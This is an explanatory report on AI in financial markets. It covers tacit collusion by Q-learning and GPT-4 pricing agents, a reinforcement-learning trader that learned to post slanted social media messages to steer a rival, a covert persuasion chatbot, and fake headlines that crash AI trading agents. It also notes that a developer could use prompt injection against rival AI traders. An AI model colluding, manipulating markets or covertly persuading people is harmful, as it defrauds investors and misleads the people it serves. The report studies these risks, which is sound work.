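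| Only the second holds back | 3.75 million | 2.5 million | $6.25 | $14.1 million | $9.4 million |

Each trader earns 12.5% more if both hold back than if both compete. But either can earn even more by buying more while the other holds back, so they normally end up competing.

The researchers replaced the traders with programs that use Q-learning, a basic form of reinforcement learning. Each program keeps a table with an estimated value, Q, for every action in every situation. After each trade it updates one entry:

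new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (profit now + ρ × best Q in the next situation)

Here α is the weight on the latest result, and ρ is the weight on future profit. The program usually chooses the action with the highest Q, but early in training it often tries other actions at random.

The market also contains noise traders, dealers, and investors who ignore news and buy when the price is low and sell when it is high. Dou and colleagues ran each experiment 1,000 times with two informed programs. When noise trading was low and many investors ignored news, the programs earned about 10% more than competing traders would. That was about three-quarters of the gain available to a perfect cartel.

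The programs colluded through a price-trigger strategy. Each remembered the previous price and the asset's previous value. If the price had moved only moderately towards the value, both traded cautiously. If it had moved too far, which usually meant that someone had bought or sold aggressively, both traded aggressively for about two rounds and earned less. The programs did not react when the experimenters disturbed the price slightly, but a larger disturbance triggered this punishment. When the experimenters removed the previous price from the programs' memory, the extra profit fell to zero, which is good evidence that the threat of punishment sustained the collusion.

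The strategy works only if each program can infer from the price how the other traded. Heavy noise trading prevents this. A shortage of investors who ignore news also prevents it, because dealers then react strongly to any sign of informed trading, and the informed programs have to trade so cautiously that the price mostly reflects noise.

The programs still made extra profit in those markets, but for a different reason. Suppose an aggressive order earns $11 on average and a cautious one earns $10, and α is 0.1. Leaving future profit aside, one unlucky loss of $90 cuts the estimate for the aggressive order from $11 to $0.90. The program then switches to cautious orders and rarely places the aggressive ones that would correct the estimate. A lucky profit of $112 raises the estimate to $21.10, but the program keeps placing aggressive orders, which soon correct the error. Bad luck therefore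 has a more lasting effect than good luck, so both programs become too cautious, which happens to benefit them both.

Dou and colleagues call this collusion through "artificial stupidity", and the price-trigger version collusion through "artificial intelligence". They compared the two by forcing one program to trade aggressively for one round, which earned that program more and lost the other money. When there was little noise, both programs then traded aggressively as a punishment. When there was a lot of noise, the second program did not react, and the first went back to cautious trading even though the aggressive order had earned more.

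When there was little noise trading, almost all the profit came from the investors who ignored news. When there was more, noise traders paid part of it. Other traders also faced a less liquid market and less accurate prices. Both kinds of collusion generally weakened as the number of informed programs in the market grew.

The programs needed between 20 million and 50 billion rounds to settle on a strategy. At one round per second during American trading hours, even 20 million rounds would take more than three years. Trading firms can train programs much faster in simulations, but programs that different firms trained separately might not learn to cooperate.

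### Collusion in goods markets

Economists had already found similar behaviour in simulated shops. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues had two Q-learning programs set prices for competing products. In their main experiment, a perfect cartel would have earned about 51% more than competing firms, and the programs got about 85% of that gain. When the experimenters made one program cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both then gradually returned to high prices.

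Collusion is easier between shops than between traders, because a shop can see a rival's price directly, while a trader sees only a market price that also reflects noise. The possible gain for shops was also much larger than the 12.5% available to two informed traders.

Language models can reach high prices without millions of practice rounds. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had agents based on OpenAI's GPT-4 set prices in a similar market for 300 rounds. The experimenters told the agents to seek long-term profit but did not mention collusion. The agents charged more than firms would under competition, and their written plans often mentioned avoiding a price war. Small changes to the instructions affected how high the prices went. Two firms could therefore end up colluding by giving ordinary business instructions to the same kind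 of model.

The best-known legal case about pricing software involves RealPage, which supplies competing American landlords with software that recommends rents. The US Justice Department and several states sued the company in August 2024, alleging that it used landlords' confidential data to help them avoid competing with each other. RealPage denied this and pointed out that landlords could reject its recommendations. In a settlement proposed in November 2025, it admitted no wrongdoing and paid no fine. It agreed not to use competitors' unpublished data to recommend current rents, and to train its models on such data only if it was at least a year old.

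RealPage's influence came from having many competing customers, so it did not need software far better than everyone else's. An AI developer that advised rival traders or shops could gain influence in the same way. But this influence depends on selling access to a model, so it gives the developer no reason to keep the model secret.

### When one trader is far ahead

The collusion experiments gave every informed trader the same algorithm. The incentives change if one trader is much better than the others. In the example with the $10 mispricing, a developer that alone knew the share's value would buy 5 million shares and make $25 million, the same amount two colluding traders would make together, without needing to collude.

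Collusion becomes more attractive as more rivals obtain the same information as the developer. With one such rival, competition would reduce the combined profit to $22.2 million. With ten equally informed traders, it would be about $8.3 million. The developer would then gain far more from collusion, but it would have to cooperate with nine others, and the experiments suggest that cooperation is harder in larger groups.

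A leader could also exploit rivals that had learned to hold back. In a noisy market, the other program in the experiment never punished aggressive trading, so a smarter trader could make $14.1 million every round in the example instead of $12.5 million. In a less noisy market, trading aggressively would gain it $1.6 million once, then lose it about $2.8 million over two rounds of open competition. A patient leader would cooperate there, even with much simpler programs, as long as they could punish it.

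In a March 2025 draft, Dou and colleagues argued that traders would be unlikely to adopt a better algorithm to get ahead, because their rivals would have to upgrade too and everyone would end up with very little profit. That prospect deters a trader only if its rivals can upgrade soon. A developer with a lead of several months could take the extra profit until its rivals upgraded.

The best evidence on what happens when only some competitors have pricing software comes from petrol stations. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) studied German stations after such software became widely available in 2017. Where two stations competed, their profit margins rose only if both had adopted it. The increase started about a year later, which fits the idea that the programs gradually learned not to undercut each other. These programs were much simpler than a frontier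 model, and setting petrol prices differs from trading shares, but the result supports the view that a software lead over rivals doesn't help a firm collude.

A lead could be more useful for creating bubbles. A single trader that bought all 8 million shares in the earlier example would have no partner who might sell first or fail to buy. It would need $832 million and an accurate forecast of how many people would follow. If nobody followed, it would have paid exactly what the shares were worth and given up the $8 million it could have made honestly. If it had also misjudged the shares' value, it could lose far more.

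Brunnermeier's idea of asymmetric understanding helps explain why a leader might forecast its followers well. AI agents can learn how people think and respond, while people may be unable to predict what the agents will do. He compares this with a 2016 game of Go in which professional commentators first took a move by the program AlphaGo for a mistake. He presents his financial scenario as speculative. A developer with a strong unreleased model could have a similar advantage over both people and weaker AI systems. The same advantage could make tacit collusion harder, because a weaker program can't reliably punish behaviour that it misreads.

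### Evidence from live markets

No public evidence shows that AI systems have colluded or created a bubble together in a real securities market. Dou and colleagues' March 2025 draft reports that Gary Gensler, a former SEC chair, said high-frequency trading programs were already cooperating without human input. He may be right, but outsiders can't easily check. Goldstein points out that researchers have no data on which traders use which algorithms, so they can't compare prices in markets with and without the algorithms. The absence of known cases is only weak evidence that such coordination isn't happening.

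Human dealers have sustained similar behaviour. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz reported that dealers in many leading Nasdaq shares almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar, such as $20⅛. This kept the gap between their buying and selling prices at a quarter of a dollar or more. After newspapers reported the finding, dealers in several of the biggest shares suddenly began to use odd eighths, and the gap narrowed. The dealers later paid about $1 billion to settle investors' claims. Investigators had recordings of traders pressuring each other to keep to the convention, so the collusion was partly explicit.

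Professional investors have also profited from bubbles without creating them. In *Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble*, Brunnermeier and Nagel (2004) found that hedge funds invested heavily in technology shares in the late 1990s instead of betting against them. Many reduced their holdings of particular shares before those shares fell. A developer with better forecasts could lawfully do the same, without the capital or legal risk that starting a bubble would involve.

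## Moving prices with false or slanted messages

A manipulator can also try to move a price by spreading a false or slanted message. For this to work, people have to see the message, believe it and place enough orders to move the price. The manipulator then has to trade at the false price before somebody corrects it.

The Scottish trader James Alan Craig moved two companies' share prices with false tweets but made little or no money. In January 2013 he opened a Twitter account that imitated Muddy Waters, a research firm known for exposing corporate fraud. According to a complaint by the SEC (2015), he sent eight tweets in ninety minutes that falsely said the Justice Department was investigating Audience, a technology company. The shares fell sharply, and Craig bought $3,549 worth, planning to sell when the price recovered. But he missed the lowest price and made about $9, Courthouse News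 reported. Within three hours the real Muddy Waters called the tweets a hoax, and the price recovered the same day. Craig tried again the next day with another company, whose shares fell 16%, and again made little or nothing.

Mark Jakob had lost money betting against the shares of Emulex, a maker of network equipment, so in August 2000 he sent a fake press release to a news distributor he used to work for. Emulex lost $2.2 billion of its value in 16 minutes, according to *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (Wang and Saxena, 2026). Jakob made about $240,000 and was sentenced to 44 months in prison.

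### How long false news moves prices

False news has moved the whole American stock market several times, but never for long:

| Date | False message | Effect on the S&P 500 | Time until it reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 April 2013 | Explosions at the White House have injured President Obama | Lost over $136 billion, or about 1% | About five minutes |
| 22 May 2023 | A fake photograph of an explosion near the Pentagon | Fell 0.3% | A few minutes |
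| 7 April 2025 | The White House may pause most new tariffs for 90 days | Gained $2.4 trillion | About 23 minutes |

Hackers sent the 2013 message from the Twitter account of the Associated Press, a news agency. Fast trading firms reacted by cancelling their orders, according to Carrier Management (2013), so each sale moved the price further. Someone who had sold $100 million of the index short beforehand and bought it back at the lowest price would have made only about $1 million. Buying that much when so few orders remained would also have pushed the price back up.

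The fake image of a Pentagon explosion was possibly the first AI-generated picture to move the market, according to Bloomberg Law's *Fake AI Photo of Pentagon Blast Went Viral, Tripped Stocks* (2023). It spread through the Russian state outlet RT and an account that posed as Bloomberg News. The local fire department denied there had been an explosion before 10:30 that morning.

The tariff report had by far the largest effect, though it apparently began as a mistake. Axios' *Markets lurch on false Trump tariff pause report* (2025) traced it to one person who misread a comment by a White House adviser. According to Michigan Public (2025), accounts on X repeated the claim, then the television channel CNBC discussed it, and Reuters followed with a headline citing CNBC. Investors had been selling shares for days because of the tariffs and were desperate for good news.

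The S&P 500 was worth roughly $42 trillion, so a trader who held $100 million of it during the ten-minute rise would have gained over $5 million. Wealth Professional's *Fake headline sends Wall Street into US$2.4 trillion whiplash* puts the rise between 10:08 and 10:18. The best-known account to spread the claim posted it at about 10:13, so anyone who waited for that post missed part of the rise.

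Each of these messages spread because it seemed to come from a trusted source, or because people already hoped or feared it was true. None needed skilful writing. They usually stopped spreading when someone checked the facts, which takes minutes for a reported explosion in Washington but can take hours for a claim about a small company.

### The Citrini scenario

A forecast is harder to disprove than a false statement of fact. On 22 February 2026, Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, published an essay set in June 2028 and described it as "a scenario, not a prediction". In the scenario, AI had taken so many office jobs that American unemployment had reached 10.2% and the S&P 500 had fallen 38%. AI agents avoided card fees, and cheap new apps took business from the delivery company DoorDash.

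Vlastelica and Ford report in *Taleb, Citrini fuel AI scare trade* that DoorDash, American Express and the investment firms KKR and Blackstone each fell at least 6% the next day. Visa, Mastercard and Uber, which the essay also named, fell at least 4%. The S&P 500 fell 1%.

The essay is only one of several possible causes of the fall in the index. President Trump had raised a new tariff on imports from 10% to 15% over the weekend. Choe (2026), in *Stocks drop after Trump ramps up new tariffs*, attributed the day's losses to the tariff and to fears about AI, without mentioning Citrini. The investor Nassim Taleb had also warned of bankruptcies among software companies, and IBM's 13% fall followed Anthropic's article on COBOL. The index had also fallen 1.6% eleven days earlier amid similar fears about AI (Fortune, 2026), when there was no such essay.

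The evidence is stronger for the named companies, which fell at least three to five percentage points more than the index. That gap probably overstates the essay's effect, because investors were already selling companies that AI might harm, and news reports tend to list the shares that fell furthest. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* includes an event study of the same days, in which trading in financial companies rose about 45% above normal, less than half the rise among the software and infrastructure companies used for comparison. This suggests investors were worried about much more than the essay's financial scenario, although the sample was small and did not focus on the companies Citrini named.

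Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, published a rebuttal within days. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* that the firm pointed out that job advertisements for software engineers had risen 11% in a year. But nobody could prove the scenario wrong the way a fire department can deny a report of an explosion.

Citrini reportedly said it had not bet against the companies it named, and there is no public evidence that the essay was insincere. But an AI developer could publish a similar forecast after placing such bets. Investors might take it more seriously than Citrini's because the developer can test models they can't. Short sellers already publish research on companies they have bet against, which is generally lawful if they believe what they write and don't mislead readers about their positions. A developer that exaggerated what its internal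 model could do would be manipulating the market, but outsiders would find this hard to prove.

### A trading program that learned to post

A trading program might learn to spread misleading messages without anyone telling it to. *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (Byrd, 2025) tested this on a simulated exchange that replayed five days of real orders for eight companies' shares and one index fund. Two programs traded alongside these orders.

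The first program used reinforcement learning. About every 30 seconds, it read the order book and its own holdings and chose two numbers. One set how many shares to buy or sell. The program could own or be short at most 1,000 shares. The other number, between −1 and 1, set the mood of a social media post. Byrd's software turned that number into words such as "extremely negative" and gave them to Llama 3.2, a small language model from Meta, which wrote the post in the style of an opinionated stock analyst. The program received a reward when its portfolio gained value, and it had no information about what either number did.

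The second program, the target, took about one random sample a minute of recent posts, including many that Byrd had generated in advance from the real orders. A separate language model labelled each post positive, neutral or negative, and the target traded in the direction of the prevailing sentiment.

Byrd compared trading with and without the first program's posts. With the posts, the program's average profit per session rose 50%, from about $533 to $803, and it made more money on seven of the nine securities. Byrd concluded that the program had learned to steer the target into trades that benefited the program.

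But the target's average loss rose by only about $2.45, from $17.30 to $19.75. Almost all of the extra $270 therefore came from the replayed orders, which could not react, whereas real traders would have changed their offers or left. The target also never learned to distrust the posts.

The gain may also be partly luck. Profits varied so much between trials that, if the trials were independent, the standard error of the $270 gain would be about $200. Byrd reported no significance test. Byrd also measured the program's profit on the same hour of trading used to train it. When Byrd tested it without the target on a later half-hour, its average profit dropped from over $500 to about $20. The experiment shows how a program could discover manipulation by trial and error, but it is weak evidence of how much money the manipulation would make.

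On real forums, the effect of AI-written posts seems to depend on where they appear. *Social Finance in the Age of AI* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied posts from 2022 to 2024. On Seeking Alpha, where editors review articles, AI-written content helped prices reflect information. On the Reddit forum r/WallStreetBets, which the paper describes as unmoderated, it increased noise trading. A manipulator would have more success on r/WallStreetBets, but mostly with the kinds of shares its members like to trade.

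### How well AI persuades people

AI systems can persuade people better than human experts, at least in written conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. Conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the topics and researched them in advance.

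The AI systems shifted opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Eight hours of coaching, in which debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them, narrowed the gap but did not close it. The gap disappeared when the experimenters made the AI write messages as short as the debaters' and at the same speed.

The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from how much it can write. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and people were poor at telling them apart.

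In the last experiment, each participant could give part of a real £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. A conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 raised donations by about 21 pence per person compared with a conversation on an unrelated topic, while professional fundraisers raised them by about 7 pence.

People are much harder to persuade when they have not agreed to discuss the topic. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) recruited 3,160 people to use a custom chatbot. After a month of ordinary use, some participants received a version that covertly argued against their view on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. This version was meant to raise the subject only when it fitted the conversation.

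Eight weeks of this moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations. Other participants had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end of the study, which moved their opinions by 0.36 standard deviations. In a yes-or-no vote, these effects would correspond to about 1 and 21 percentage points.

This is partly because the subject rarely came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the covert group never encountered it, even after the experimenters added features that encouraged users to discuss economics. But even for people who did receive the arguments, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations. Users also rated the covert chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

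### From opinions to trades

The effects of AI persuasion can fade, but this matters less in markets, where a manipulator needs people to stay persuaded only until it has sold its shares. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the AI's effect on opinions fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and its effect on donations was undetectable after four and a half months.

Other differences make manipulation harder. People are harder to persuade to risk their savings than to give away part of a £1 bonus. A sceptical voter can cancel out only one persuaded voter, but a fund that recognises a false claim can sell as many shares as thousands of persuaded people buy, and profit by doing so.

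A popular chatbot could influence many small investors at once. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* compared trading during ChatGPT outages with trading at similar times when ChatGPT was working, and found that access to it increases trading by individuals. This is evidence that a chatbot's answers affect people's orders, but it doesn't show that the chatbot's owner could choose which shares they buy.

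Suppose a million users ask a chatbot about the same share on one day, and a slanted answer leads 1% of them to buy $1,000 worth each. If the share again moves 2% on a typical day and has $500 million of daily trading, their $10 million of orders would raise its price by about 0.28%. A developer that bought the most profitable number of shares beforehand would make only about $4,000 by the earlier rule of thumb for price impact, before the cost of selling them. If the chatbot persuaded 21% of users instead, the price would rise about 1.3% and the profit would be about $400,000, but the answers would have to be so one-sided that users might well notice. Even that profit is tiny compared with what the developer could lose if customers stopped trusting its product.

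### AI traders as targets

AI traders may be easier to fool than people, and many more of them may react the same way at the same time. By September 2026 the brokerage Robinhood had reported more than 150,000 accounts in which AI agents trade. Wang and Saxena gave three inexpensive public models, from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Google, a position in a share and then a fake headline. All three sold the whole position, and they did the same when given the fake Emulex press release from 2000.

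Wang and Saxena then simulated a market with hundreds of agents that made decisions like these. With 400 agents, one fake headline caused a crash in every run, because each agent sold everything in a single order and the orders arrived at almost the same time. The rule that pauses trading in large American shares after sharp price moves never triggered in 300 runs.

Simple protections prevented these crashes, including an automatic halt that stops an agent's orders without waiting for the language model to respond and a fixed limit on losses that the model can't override. Wang and Saxena reviewed 15 academic designs for AI traders, and none described such a halt or a way to check both a news item's source and whether other sources confirmed it. Commercial trading firms may have better protections, and a real market contains people and funds that would buy after an unjustified fall.

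More capable models may not solve the problem. In an experiment by Ross and colleagues, cited by Wang and Saxena, AI traders that read the same misleading commentary made similar pricing mistakes, and more capable models behaved more alike. If a large share of investors relied on a few models, a manipulator would only have to fool those models.

### What a private lead adds

Public models already write convincing text, and every system in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments was public. A more advanced internal model might persuade people somewhat better, but a false headline gives it only a few words to work with. Reaching people through a source they trust is harder than writing the message. The developer of a popular chatbot has that access through its public product, with or without a secret model.

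A lead in AI would be more useful against AI traders. A developer could have its internal model write thousands of versions of a news item and test which ones make public models sell. It could also hide instructions in text that an AI system will read, a technique called prompt injection. Rivals could run the same tests on public models, but the developer's stronger model might find weaknesses that theirs miss. For messages aimed at people, a lead in hacking could matter more than a lead in writing, because the false White House report moved the market only after someone broke into the Associated Press's account.

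## When a developer earns more by keeping a model than by selling access

A developer that uses its best model to trade, design drugs or write its own software needs computing power that could otherwise serve paying customers. That capacity is scarce. *AI 162 Visions of Mythos* quotes a 2026 message in which an Anthropic employee told subscribers they would reach their usage limits faster during busy weekday hours. In *The Labs 'Live in the Future', and Fear It*, Parekh (2026) put one 36-hour internal research run at 31 million tokens, worth about $1,250 at the highest list prices. If customers were waiting to buy those tokens, the run had to be worth at least that much to the developer to justify not selling them.

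### Dividing up the computing power

Suppose a developer has 100 equal blocks of computing power, and customers will pay $400 million a year for each. The developer can instead use blocks for its own projects, starting with the most profitable project. The first block it keeps earns $1 billion a year, and each further block earns $50 million less than the one before.

The tenth block the developer keeps earns $550 million, more than the $400 million a customer would pay for it. The thirteenth earns $400 million, the same as selling it would. The fourteenth would earn only $350 million, so the developer should sell it.

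| Blocks kept | Blocks sold | Own projects earn | Customers pay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | $0 | $40.0 billion | $40.0 billion |
| 5 | 95 | $4.5 billion | $38.0 billion | $42.5 billion |
| 13 | 87 | $9.1 billion | $34.8 billion | $43.9 billion |
| 20 | 80 | $10.5 billion | $32.0 billion | $42.5 billion |
| 100 (80 of them idle) | 0 | $10.5 billion | $0 | $10.5 billion |

In general, a developer with N blocks that keeps n of them makes

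V(n) + p(N − n)

where V(n) is what its own projects earn and p is the price of a block. The total is highest where V′(n) = p, which means that the last block it keeps earns exactly what a customer would pay. If selling more blocks would force the developer to cut its price, p stands for the extra revenue from one more sale.

A developer usually earns the most by keeping some blocks and selling the rest. A few of its own projects are worth far more than the price customers pay, but it soon runs out of projects worth doing. Even if a better internal model doubled what every project earned, while customers still paid $400 million for an older model, the developer would keep only 17 blocks.

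If each block earned only $5 million less than the one before, the hundredth would still earn $505 million, and the developer would keep all 100 blocks. Whether developers stop selling access therefore depends on how quickly they run out of good projects. In trading they would run out quickly, because large orders move prices. In AI research they might not, since a better model could make all their later work more valuable.

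### The cost of keeping a model secret

The example assumes that the developer's own projects earn the same whether or not anyone else has the model. In practice, when a developer sells access to its best model, competitors can use it too, which can reduce what the developer's own projects earn.

Suppose releasing the model halves what the developer's own projects earn. The developer would keep 5 blocks and make $40.25 billion in total. If it kept the model secret and sold an older one for $300 million a block, it would keep 15 blocks and make $35.25 billion. Secrecy would earn more only if customers would pay at least $358 million a block for the older model, about 90% of the price of the new one.

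These numbers are invented, but they show why the size of the private lead matters. Customers will pay nearly full price for a developer's older model if it is still better than anything rivals sell, but many will leave if a rival sells a better one.

Delaying a release also costs the developer money. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, argued in a passage quoted by Willison (2026) that developers recover much of a model's training cost in the few months after its release, before competitors catch up and profit margins shrink. If a new model would bring in an extra $1 billion a month until rivals matched it, a fifteen-week delay like Anthropic's with Mythos would cost about $3.5 billion.

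On the other hand, once a model is on sale, rivals can train their own models on its answers, a technique called distillation. *How the AI Labs Make Profit (Maybe, Eventually)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that this helps open-weight developers catch up within 6 to 12 months. The post adds that companies such as Cursor, which sells a coding tool built on other developers' models, can record which suggestions programmers accept and use that data to train their own models.

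But developers also learn from their customers. Gertz and Kilcrease (2026) report in *Who Will Make Money on AI?* that the success of both ChatGPT and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, apparently surprised the companies that made them. A developer that kept its models to itself would have to guess which uses were most valuable. It could guess badly, as OpenAI did with its video app Sora, which was popular at first but cost more to run than it could earn.

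Sometimes a developer has to keep a model whether or not that is profitable. The Information's *Trump Administration Asks OpenAI to Stagger Release of New Model* reported a request of this kind, over security concerns, in June 2026. The developer then has a private lead it did not choose. It still gives up revenue when it uses the new model, because the same chips could serve an older model to customers. According to Mills, some people want this arrangement to be permanent, with the most advanced models staying inside the companies and outsiders getting products based on them for business, science and mathematics.

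### Complementary assets

A developer can also earn little from its own projects because it lacks the other assets they need. The economist David Teece argued in *Profiting from Technological Innovation* (1986) that when competitors can copy an invention, much of the profit goes to whoever owns the complementary assets, such as factories, distribution and customer service.

One of his examples was EMI, a British music and electronics company that invented the CT scanner, which builds images of the body from X-rays. EMI began selling it in the United States in 1973. The machine was complicated, so hospitals needed training and fast repairs, and established medical equipment companies such as General Electric were better at providing them. EMI lost its lead within six years and had left the scanner business by the eighth year.

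An AI developer entering a new industry could end up like EMI, which invented the CT scanner but lost the market to companies better equipped to sell and service it. To sell software, a developer needs little beyond the programmers, computers and customers it already has. To trade, it needs market data and connections to exchanges, which it could buy. To sell drugs, it needs laboratories, regulators' approval and patients for clinical trials, and a better model can't make a two-year trial finish in a month.

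The owners of complementary assets may also stop needing the developer. The humanoid robot company Figure ended its collaboration with OpenAI in 2025 to build its own models, because it needed AI designed around its robots. Peterson (2026), in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, contrasts Figure with a laboratory that can send questions to an outside model and test the answers.

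A company that discovers a drug can patent it, typically for 20 years from the application, so a four-month lead in AI could produce income long after everyone else had a model just as good. Trading methods usually lack this protection.

### How much OpenAI and Anthropic need to earn

Developers have a stronger motive to use their models themselves if selling access won't earn enough to satisfy investors. Peterson calculated how much revenue OpenAI and Anthropic would need to justify their valuations in 2026 funding rounds, which were $852 billion for OpenAI in March and $965 billion for Anthropic in May.

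The calculation treats a company as worth all the cash it will ever produce, with later cash counting for less. In its main version, the formula is

P = Σ Rₜmₜ/(1 + r)ᵗ + R₁₀m₁₀(1 + g)/[(r − g)(1 + r)¹⁰]

P is the company's valuation. Rₜ is its revenue in year t, and mₜ is the fraction of revenue left as cash after running costs, taxes and investment. The discount rate, r, is the annual return investors demand. The sum covers the first ten years, and the last term covers all later years, when cash grows at rate g.

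Peterson assumed that revenue grows by the same percentage every year, from about $24 billion for OpenAI and $47 billion for Anthropic. He also assumed that both companies start by losing 10 cents for each dollar of revenue, that their margins improve steadily over ten years, and that growth then slows to 2%. He then solved the formula for revenue in year ten:

| | Reference case | Optimistic case |
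|---|---|---|
| Discount rate | 15% | 10% |
| Cash margin in year ten | 25% | 40% |
| OpenAI's revenue in year ten | $1.32 trillion | $347 billion |
| Anthropic's revenue in year ten | $1.47 trillion | $386 billion |
| Combined | $2.79 trillion | $733 billion |

The two cases differ so much mainly because of the discount rate. A dollar that arrives in ten years is worth about 25 cents today at a 15% discount rate and 39 cents at 10%. About three-quarters of each company's value in the reference case comes from cash that arrives after year ten, so the result depends heavily on profits that nobody can forecast well.

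Even the optimistic case requires OpenAI's revenue to grow by 31% a year and Anthropic's by 23%. In Peterson's illustration, 200 million consumer subscriptions and 100 million business accounts would bring OpenAI about $53 billion a year. It would need roughly another $295 billion from its API, which charges other companies by usage to use its models in their software. If the world spent $5 trillion on AI software and services in 2036, the two companies would need 15% of that spending in the optimistic case and 56% in the reference case.

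The targets have since risen. At the valuations news reports discussed in autumn 2026 ($1.43 trillion for OpenAI and $2 trillion for Anthropic), Peterson's combined requirement is $5.37 trillion in the reference case and $1.41 trillion in the optimistic case.

Peterson also looked for signs of other income in 61 public documents. In January 2026, OpenAI's finance chief proposed licensing deals and payments that depend on results, which could give the company a share of the income from a drug its model helped discover. OpenAI also had an advertising business, and both companies had invested in firms that install AI for customers. But Peterson's benchmark for service businesses, the consulting company Accenture, produces about $11 billion of cash a year, or 3% of the $330 billion that OpenAI would need in year ten of the reference case.

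Peterson concludes that selling access could support the valuations under demanding assumptions, so the paper does not establish that it will fail. He can't tell what investors expected when they bought their shares, or whether they paid too much. He also could not estimate what the partnerships are worth, because the terms of most are secret. A developer can collect royalties on work done with a model that anyone can buy, so its need for other income is weak evidence that it will keep its best models to itself.

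Developers' computing bills give them a reason to sell access. According to Reuters reports cited by Peterson, Anthropic had committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over about a decade, and would owe roughly 80% of it even if it didn't use the capacity. The full commitment averages about $52 billion a year, more than Anthropic's annualized revenue in May. Customers' monthly payments can help cover these bills right away, while a drug developed with the model may earn nothing for ten years.

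### Arguments for keeping the best models

Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell*, a newsletter article from July 2026, makes the commercial case for secrecy. According to the article, a developer with a long lead should sell access to its models at a high markup, while developers that are equally advanced should instead sell products built on their models, because competition pushes down the price of access.

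The article puts OpenAI and Anthropic between these cases, with a narrow lead over Chinese open-weight developers and over Google, Meta and SpaceX, which depend less on AI profits. Since the two companies will soon have to compete on products anyway, the article suggests they keep their best models and use them to build products that competitors with older models can't match.

When the price of access is low, a developer gives up less revenue by keeping a model secret, but a narrow lead also makes customers more willing to leave and gives the developer less time before rivals catch up. With a four-month lead, it might finish a good accounting program first, but its rivals could soon build a similar one. The developer would keep its advantage only if customers found it hard to switch. Big Technology acknowledges that the strategy would probably destroy the developers' API revenue.

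Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, rejected the idea that week. "I want to put that in everyone's hands," he said, and called concentrated power over AI "a terrifying thing". He gave a similar warning in August, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026). These statements do not bind OpenAI, which also had a financial reason to reassure its customers.

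Altman had described a different plan in 2019, when OpenAI had no product to sell. He said that once the company had built a generally intelligent system, it would "ask it to figure out a way to generate an investment return". Gertz and Kilcrease point out that a developer could still do this. If its model picked shares successfully, the developer might make more money by trading than by selling the model.

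The Effective Altruism Forum post predicts that developers will start with trading and drug discovery. It argues that they can't stay unprofitable much longer, because they can get only about one more very large funding round. They also can't easily raise prices while cheaper models are nearly as good. Trading suits them because the industry is large and many of their staff used to work in it.

The post also claims that the total value of a trading advantage is inversely proportional to the number of firms that have it. In Kyle's model, the total falls more slowly. A hundred traders with the same forecast would together make a hundredth of what one could make alone under the post's rule, but they make about a fifth in the earlier example.

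Even so, a developer that sold the forecast to those hundred traders could charge them no more than that fifth in total. That limit is a good reason to keep a trading system secret, as Renaissance did when it closed its Medallion fund to outsiders. It is a weaker reason to withhold a general-purpose model, which most customers want for work other than trading. A developer could sell access to the model and keep only its trading software and data private.

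The argument is stronger when the internal project is AI research. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that a leading developer will have less and less reason to release its best models. To release one, it has to build safeguards and interfaces, arrange secure access through cloud companies, and train the model for tasks its own researchers don't need, such as making slides. This slows work on the next model. Patel thinks a developer would expect to make far more money by reaching superintelligence first than by selling a little more of its current AI.

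In terms of the earlier example, Patel is describing a project whose returns fall slowly and might even rise. But the developer has to pay for its computers in the meantime, and it could do that by selling older models. It would therefore probably keep selling models, but they would be further behind the ones it uses itself.

### What developers have done

OpenAI and Anthropic have both moved into businesses beyond selling access:

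| Business | Developer's financial interest | Did it use a model that customers could not get? |
|---|---|---|
| Thrive Holdings, which owns accounting and IT firms (December 2025) | OpenAI owns a stake of undisclosed size | No public evidence |
| Protein experiments with Ginkgo Bioworks (February 2026) | OpenAI's share, if any, is undisclosed | No, GPT-5 was on sale |
| A services company with Blackstone, Goldman Sachs and others (May 2026) | Anthropic reportedly has a minority stake and committed about $300 million | No public evidence |
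| OpenAI Deployment Company (May 2026) | OpenAI owns a majority | No public evidence |
| Anthropic's own drug research (2026) | Anthropic owns the programmes | Unknown |

The service businesses mostly help other companies use AI, so they would gain little from a model those companies weren't allowed to have. OpenAI also has to share the gains from its Deployment Company. It promised outside investors a minimum return of 17.5%, according to an Axios report cited by Peterson.

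The Ginkgo project fits Teece's theory well. GPT-5 proposed experiments for making proteins more cheaply, and Ginkgo's automated laboratory carried them out. The partners reported that the cost of producing one protein fell by 40%. Ginkgo owned the laboratory, and it now sells a mix of chemicals based on the results.

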